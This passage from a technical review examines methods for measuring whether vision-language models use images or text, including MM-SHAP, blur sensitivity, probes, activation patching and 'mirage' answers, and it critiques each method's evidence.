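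Sampling adds noise to every Shapley value. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that this has very little effect on dataset averages because the errors cancel. Errors in the signed values do cancel, but MM-SHAP takes absolute values before averaging, which turns noise around zero into a positive contribution. Since the numbers of text tokens and image patches are similar, this noise tends to pull the image's share towards 50%. Repeating the calculation with more samples would show how large the effect is.

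#### The right part of the image

A visual share of 60% could come from the object that the caption describes or from irrelevant parts of the image. One photograph that Parcalabescu and Frank examined shows hands and a phone, and the foil replaces "phone" with "keyboard". LXMERT gave the caption a 99.5% probability of matching and the foil 99.4%. The part of the image showing the phone raised the foil's score, although the phone was evidence against the foil.

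This error is visible only in the values of individual patches. These values also differ between models. The word "keyboard" correctly lowered ALBEF's matching score but raised those of CLIP and LXMERT.

### Models that write text

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) extended MM-SHAP to generative models, which produce one token after another, each with its own probability. For each output token, they calculated a Shapley value for every input token and image patch, then divided these values by the sum of their absolute values so that every output token counted equally. They then averaged the results over the whole reply and calculated the textual share as before.

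They tested four 7-billion-parameter models on 100 items from each dataset. The table shows the results for VQA. In one condition, the model explained its answer afterwards, and in the other it wrote out its reasoning first.

| | Accuracy, direct answer (%) | Accuracy after reasoning (%) | Textual share, answer (%) | Textual share, later explanation (%) | Textual share, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
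| BakLLaVA | 72 | 31 | 87 | 63 | 61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39 | 26 | 97 | 69 | 71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61 | 39 | 89 | 84 | 83 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86 | 84 | 85 | 83 | 83 |

The generative models' textual shares for answers were much higher than those of LXMERT, CLIP and ALBEF. Parcalabescu and Frank describe the generative models as heavily text-centred, and leave open whether the cause is their design, their training or clues in the wording of the tasks.

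These models could have a high textual share and still use the images. On VALSE's existence items, mPLUG-Owl3's textual share was 87%, but it chose the true caption for 98% of the sample. GPT-2 scored only 58% on these items from the wording alone, so mPLUG-Owl3 must have used many of the images.

The prompt probably explains part of the high textual share. For VALSE, it was a question about which of two captions, labelled A and B, was correct, and it ended with "The correct answer is: (". These words make the model produce a letter instead of an ordinary sentence, so hiding them can change the output greatly, even though the image may determine which letter the model gives. The older models received only a caption as text, so their textual shares are not directly comparable.

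The image's share was larger for explanations than for answers, sometimes much larger. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it inconsistent for a model to barely use the image when answering but rely on it when justifying the answer. A simpler possibility is that explanations contain more words that describe the picture.

A larger visual share also did not mean higher accuracy. BakLLaVA's visual share rose from 13% when it answered directly to 39% when it wrote out its reasoning, while its accuracy fell from 72% to 31%.

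Small differences in this study deserve caution. According to the text, textual shares increased on a version of the GQA dataset with more balanced answers, but in the table of results they stayed the same or fell by one to four points. The samples were small because the method is slow. A related measure, which compares the Shapley values for an answer with those for its explanation, took about 25 minutes per item for the LLaVA-NeXT models.

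*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) applies MM-SHAP to models that process music and text. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* replaces Shapley values with a related index from game theory, because separate scores don't capture how words and patches interact in models like CLIP.

### Blurring the part of the image that matters

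Another method that doesn't use accuracy is to change one part of the image and measure the effect on the whole output. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) used an object detector to find the region that a question was about, then blurred it. The sensitivity score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the blur. A score close to zero means that the blur barely changed these probabilities.

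Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of questions scored below 0.05. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% of questions scored that low when Zhang blurred only the region, compared with 6% when Zhang blurred the whole image. The model's output therefore nearly always depended on the image in some way, but often not on that region.

Low sensitivity is not always a fault, because the surroundings may be enough to answer the question, or the detector may have chosen the wrong region. The relation between sensitivity and errors also varied between tests. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of answers wrong in the least sensitive fifth of questions and none wrong in the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, another test of visual details, the error rate was lower in the least sensitive fifth (15%) than in the most sensitive fifth (25%).

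Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred whole images at seven increasing strengths. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every strength, which excludes most matches that occur by chance. Three models kept 28.7% to 48.1% of their answers throughout, averaged over twelve benchmarks, although the strongest blur made the outlines of objects unrecognisable.

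Zhou and colleagues found that the strongest blur lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 56.8% on RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE. However, about half the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. The researchers interpret this to mean that accuracy includes credit for answers that do not depend on the blurred details.

However, a model that used every photograph could produce almost the same figures. Suppose it answers about 93% of the questions correctly with clear photographs and answers "no" whenever it cannot detect the object. Under strong blur it answers "no" to everything, so its accuracy falls to about 50%. Roughly half of its answers were already "no", so blur would not change them, and about 93% of those were correct. Reporting results separately for "yes" and "no" answers would help distinguish this behaviour from a failure to use the image.

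### What probes find inside models

To find out whether a model has information that it fails to use, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but the probe learned to extract it through its own training, so the model itself may not use it. The information may also be present when a probe fails, since a better probe might find it. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

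Zhang trained probes on the image encoders of the same six models to tell blurred images from clear ones. On 83 questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B had shown low sensitivity, the probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. The encoders therefore carry information about the blur, but the models' most probable next token changed on only 2% to 11% of these questions.

Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of more than 0.65 for every model. This exaggerates the contrast. A useless probe would still be right half the time, so it would produce a gap of 0.50 for a model whose output never changed. A probe can also detect blur without identifying the blurred object, so its success does not mean that the encoder had the information needed for the answer.

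#### Reading the correct count from the decoder

Zhou and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of the language model to predict the correct count in Vo and colleagues' images of familiar things with altered parts, such as a three-legged ostrich. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered with the familiar count, a reliable probe at a middle layer gave the correct count a probability above one half in 49.8% of cases. The figure for the 7B version was 62.5%. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar count.

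This suggests that many of the errors are not simply failures to encode the extra or missing part. But the probe may have relied partly on traces of editing in the altered images, as Vo and colleagues' classifier may have.

To test which layers affect the answer, Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of original and altered images, with the same question for both images in a pair. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the original image but replaced its internal state at one layer, only at the last token of the prompt, with the state from the altered image. They then measured how far the output moved from the familiar count towards the altered one.

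The replacement had little effect in the early and middle layers. At layer 27 of 36, the average shift rose from 0.067 to 0.223, and by the final layer it reached 0.301. These shifts are in logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. A shift of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the altered count against the familiar one by about 1.35, which is usually too little to change the answer. Almost all of the increase at layer 27 occurred in the attention step, where a token's state takes in information from other tokens.

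This experiment is stronger evidence than a probe because it changes the model's activations, but the late effect has two possible explanations. The model may have the correct count early but not use it until late. Or replacing one token's state early may do little because later attention steps can still draw on the original image's tokens. The effect at the very end must also be large whenever the two images lead to different outputs, because the last token's final state determines the next word.

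Zhou and colleagues found the same late link between internal changes and the output in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a LLaVA model, but they replaced states only in the 3B model. The causal evidence therefore comes from one small model and one kind of question.

#### Text-driven answers and invented images

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues propose that models answer questions about missing images in two ways. A model may rely on the question's wording alone, or it may form an internal representation of a nonexistent image and answer from that. They suggest that both can also happen when a real image is present.

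They labelled each reply a model gave when shown the image by comparing it with the same model's reply to the same question without the image. They labelled it "mirage-like" if the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said without the image that it could not answer. They discarded all other replies. To limit differences in wording, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times, and looked for questions where one phrasing led to a mirage-like reply and another did not.

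The table compares probes trained on these pairs with a baseline given only the words of the replies. The results are for Qwen3-VL-32B, and chance is 50%.

| | Probe, image present (%) | Probe, difference with and without image (%) | Words of the reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 72.0 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | 57.8 | 79.4 | 54.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 57.2 | 76.2 | 45.5 |

The high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look. These probes were given the difference between the model's activations with and without the image, and their labels came from comparing the model's replies in the same two conditions. When the model refuses in one condition and answers confidently in the other, its activations differ too, so the probes may have detected little more than the refusal.

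The first column is more informative because its probe uses only activations with the image present. This probe beat the word baseline by 13 points on VQA-RAD but by only 3 on MMMU-Pro. A stronger text model might close that gap, as happened with the first text-only baseline on FOIL-COCO. When Ben-Levi and colleagues trained on all the labelled replies instead of the matched pairs, the word baseline beat this kind of probe on every benchmark.

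The labels are also uncertain. A model can use the image and still give the same reply it would have given without it, as with the yellow banana, so the probes predict only whether removing the image would change the reply.

The case for two kinds of mirage comes from differences between the benchmarks. GPT-5-mini judged that the question needed the image in 98% of the mirage-like examples from VQA-RAD, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much a question's text changed the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis2.5-2B, the average change was −0.41 on VQA-RAD, 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA. They infer that mirages on VQA-RAD mostly involve invented images, because the text helps the model so little.

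Another of their experiments fits this account less well. If the two kinds of mirage had different internal patterns, a probe trained on questions that need the image should do worse on questions that do not. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, such a probe scored 58.0% on questions that need the image and 58.2% on those that do not. A probe trained on questions that do not need the image scored 61.4% and 60.0% respectively. Ben-Levi and colleagues reply that a person's judgement of whether a question needs the image may differ from what the model needs.

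*Mirage Probes* states in its abstract that invented images "live in the model's visual representations", but in its limitations it describes the evidence as correlational and the two mechanisms as a hypothesis. To test that hypothesis, researchers would have to remove or alter the supposed invented image inside the model and check whether the answer changes.
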